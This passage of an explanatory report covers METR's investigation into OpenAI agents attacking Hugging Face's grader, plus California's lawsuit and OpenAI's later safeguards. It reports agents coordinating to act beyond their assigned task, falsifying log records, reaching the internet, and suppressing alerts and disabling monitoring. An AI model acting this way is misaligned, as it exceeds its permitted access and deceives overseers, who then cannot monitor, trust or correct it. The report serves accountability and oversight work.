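OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They worked at the company's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

METR found that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the grader worked than in getting the answers to their test. Many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so the answers would have been little use to them. This finding corrected the accepted account of why the attack happened. KQED relays OpenAI's explanation that the models thought Hugging Face might be storing the answers, and Hugging Face described the motive in much the same way. A company that only hid the answers more carefully would leave the main motive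 in place.

METR also found that of the 533 agents on the message board before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. In their traces, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task and wrote that one reason for joining was to help the other agents. A trace can leave out what determined a model's behaviour, but here the investigators could compare the traces with the agents' actions and their messages to each other.

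#### Access

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. METR tested the larger set by picking 100 messages at random and checking it for the agents that had sent them. It concluded that the transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, although many of the transcripts had small gaps.

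This was far more than the totals Guidehouse received when it checked Meta's housing ads. But the investigators had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The log's design caused some of the gaps. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators had to estimate the order of events, and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, which did much to end the attack. METR could not establish why they stopped.

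The agents had also falsified parts of the record in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out others. Developers can reduce this risk by denying agents access to the software that writes the log.

The hardest problem was the volume of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. The investigators analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run some of the attackers. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. In one case it missed a large amount of data, and in another it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also summarised a plainly malicious action by one agent without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie.

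#### Scope

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. That left out both the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned and collaborated, whether they hid their actions and whether the test had encouraged them. METR did not examine three questions that a regulator would probably have started with: whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

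#### Redaction

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report before publication. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages from the raw traces, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

A less visible limit was METR's dependence on good relations with AI companies. It also didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR acknowledges that these concerns affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not need an invitation.

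### 27 incidents or more than 80

OpenAI also lost control of its agents on occasions other than the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September the company disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally. California's complaint, filed on 16 November, says that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had told the public about only 27.

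By the state's figures, OpenAI had published at most a third of the incidents it knew about. The rest may include many minor ones, such as an agent briefly reaching a website it should not have, and the company may still have been investigating some of them. Without a description of them, the public can't tell whether OpenAI left them out because they were trivial or embarrassing.

| How the information came out | What it revealed | What remained hidden |
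|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own announcements | The Hugging Face attack, and 27 incidents in all | More than 50 other incidents |
| METR's investigation, at OpenAI's invitation | What about 1,200 agents did, wrote and reasoned | Whether the safeguards were adequate, and anything outside the agreed dates |
| California's investigation | That there had been more than 80 incidents | Details of most of them, according to the state |

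OpenAI let METR read about 1,300 raw transcripts, whereas the state complains that it received blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, voluntary disclosure told METR much more about the July attack than the state's lawyers learned, even though the state can issue subpoenas. But Hugging Face already knew about the incident that OpenAI invited METR to study, and it took an official investigation to establish how many others there had been.

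A group of 15 states also demanded information after the attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

#### The legal case

SB 53 did not cover the attack, so California is relying on two older laws. The first, its Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight that it did not provide. The second is public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone with an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them.

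The state wants a court to order OpenAI to end the practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could instead count each person OpenAI misled, which would make the total far larger. An order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, just as losing its permit mattered more to Cruise than its fines.

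OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including technical and independent reports, and would keep working with the Attorney General. In the remarks Boone quotes, Pusateri did not dispute the figures of 80 and 27.

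Pusateri's point about the other labs is fair, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed breakouts that summer. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to weaken the safeguards during the tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that this allowed the company to test the models' hacking abilities fully. Testing a model that refuses to hack would reveal little about how dangerous it could become. But neither point answers the charge that OpenAI told the public its tests were more secure than they were.

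A better objection to the lawsuit is that it may discourage companies from counting incidents, the same problem as with carmakers' crash reports. The state could cite more than 80 incidents only because OpenAI had found and counted them. As with crash data, the remedy is a minimum standard for how every company logs and reviews tests, which dropping the case would not provide.

### What OpenAI changed

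OpenAI has changed its practices considerably since July, though most of the evidence for this comes from the company itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a major reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", so it is not yet a promise that the documents will meet aviation's standards.

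OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central system can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

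In September, two months after the attack, a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI responded to this warning by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. So the first repairs had not fully worked, but the company responded much faster than it had in July. The pause must have been expensive for a company competing to release the best model.

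The 35-second limit would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI took days to discover the problem. Automatic detection is the more important change, but it depends on monitoring that agents can't interfere with. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It is encouraging that the company found and published this problem, but the same weakness could defeat the automatic stop.

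Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these claims. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company is letting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from a secure site within the company. The evaluations include subjects that were off limits to METR in August. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but it is a voluntary pilot. An assessor could start with the simplest claim by having someone order a halt without warning and timing how long the model keeps writing.
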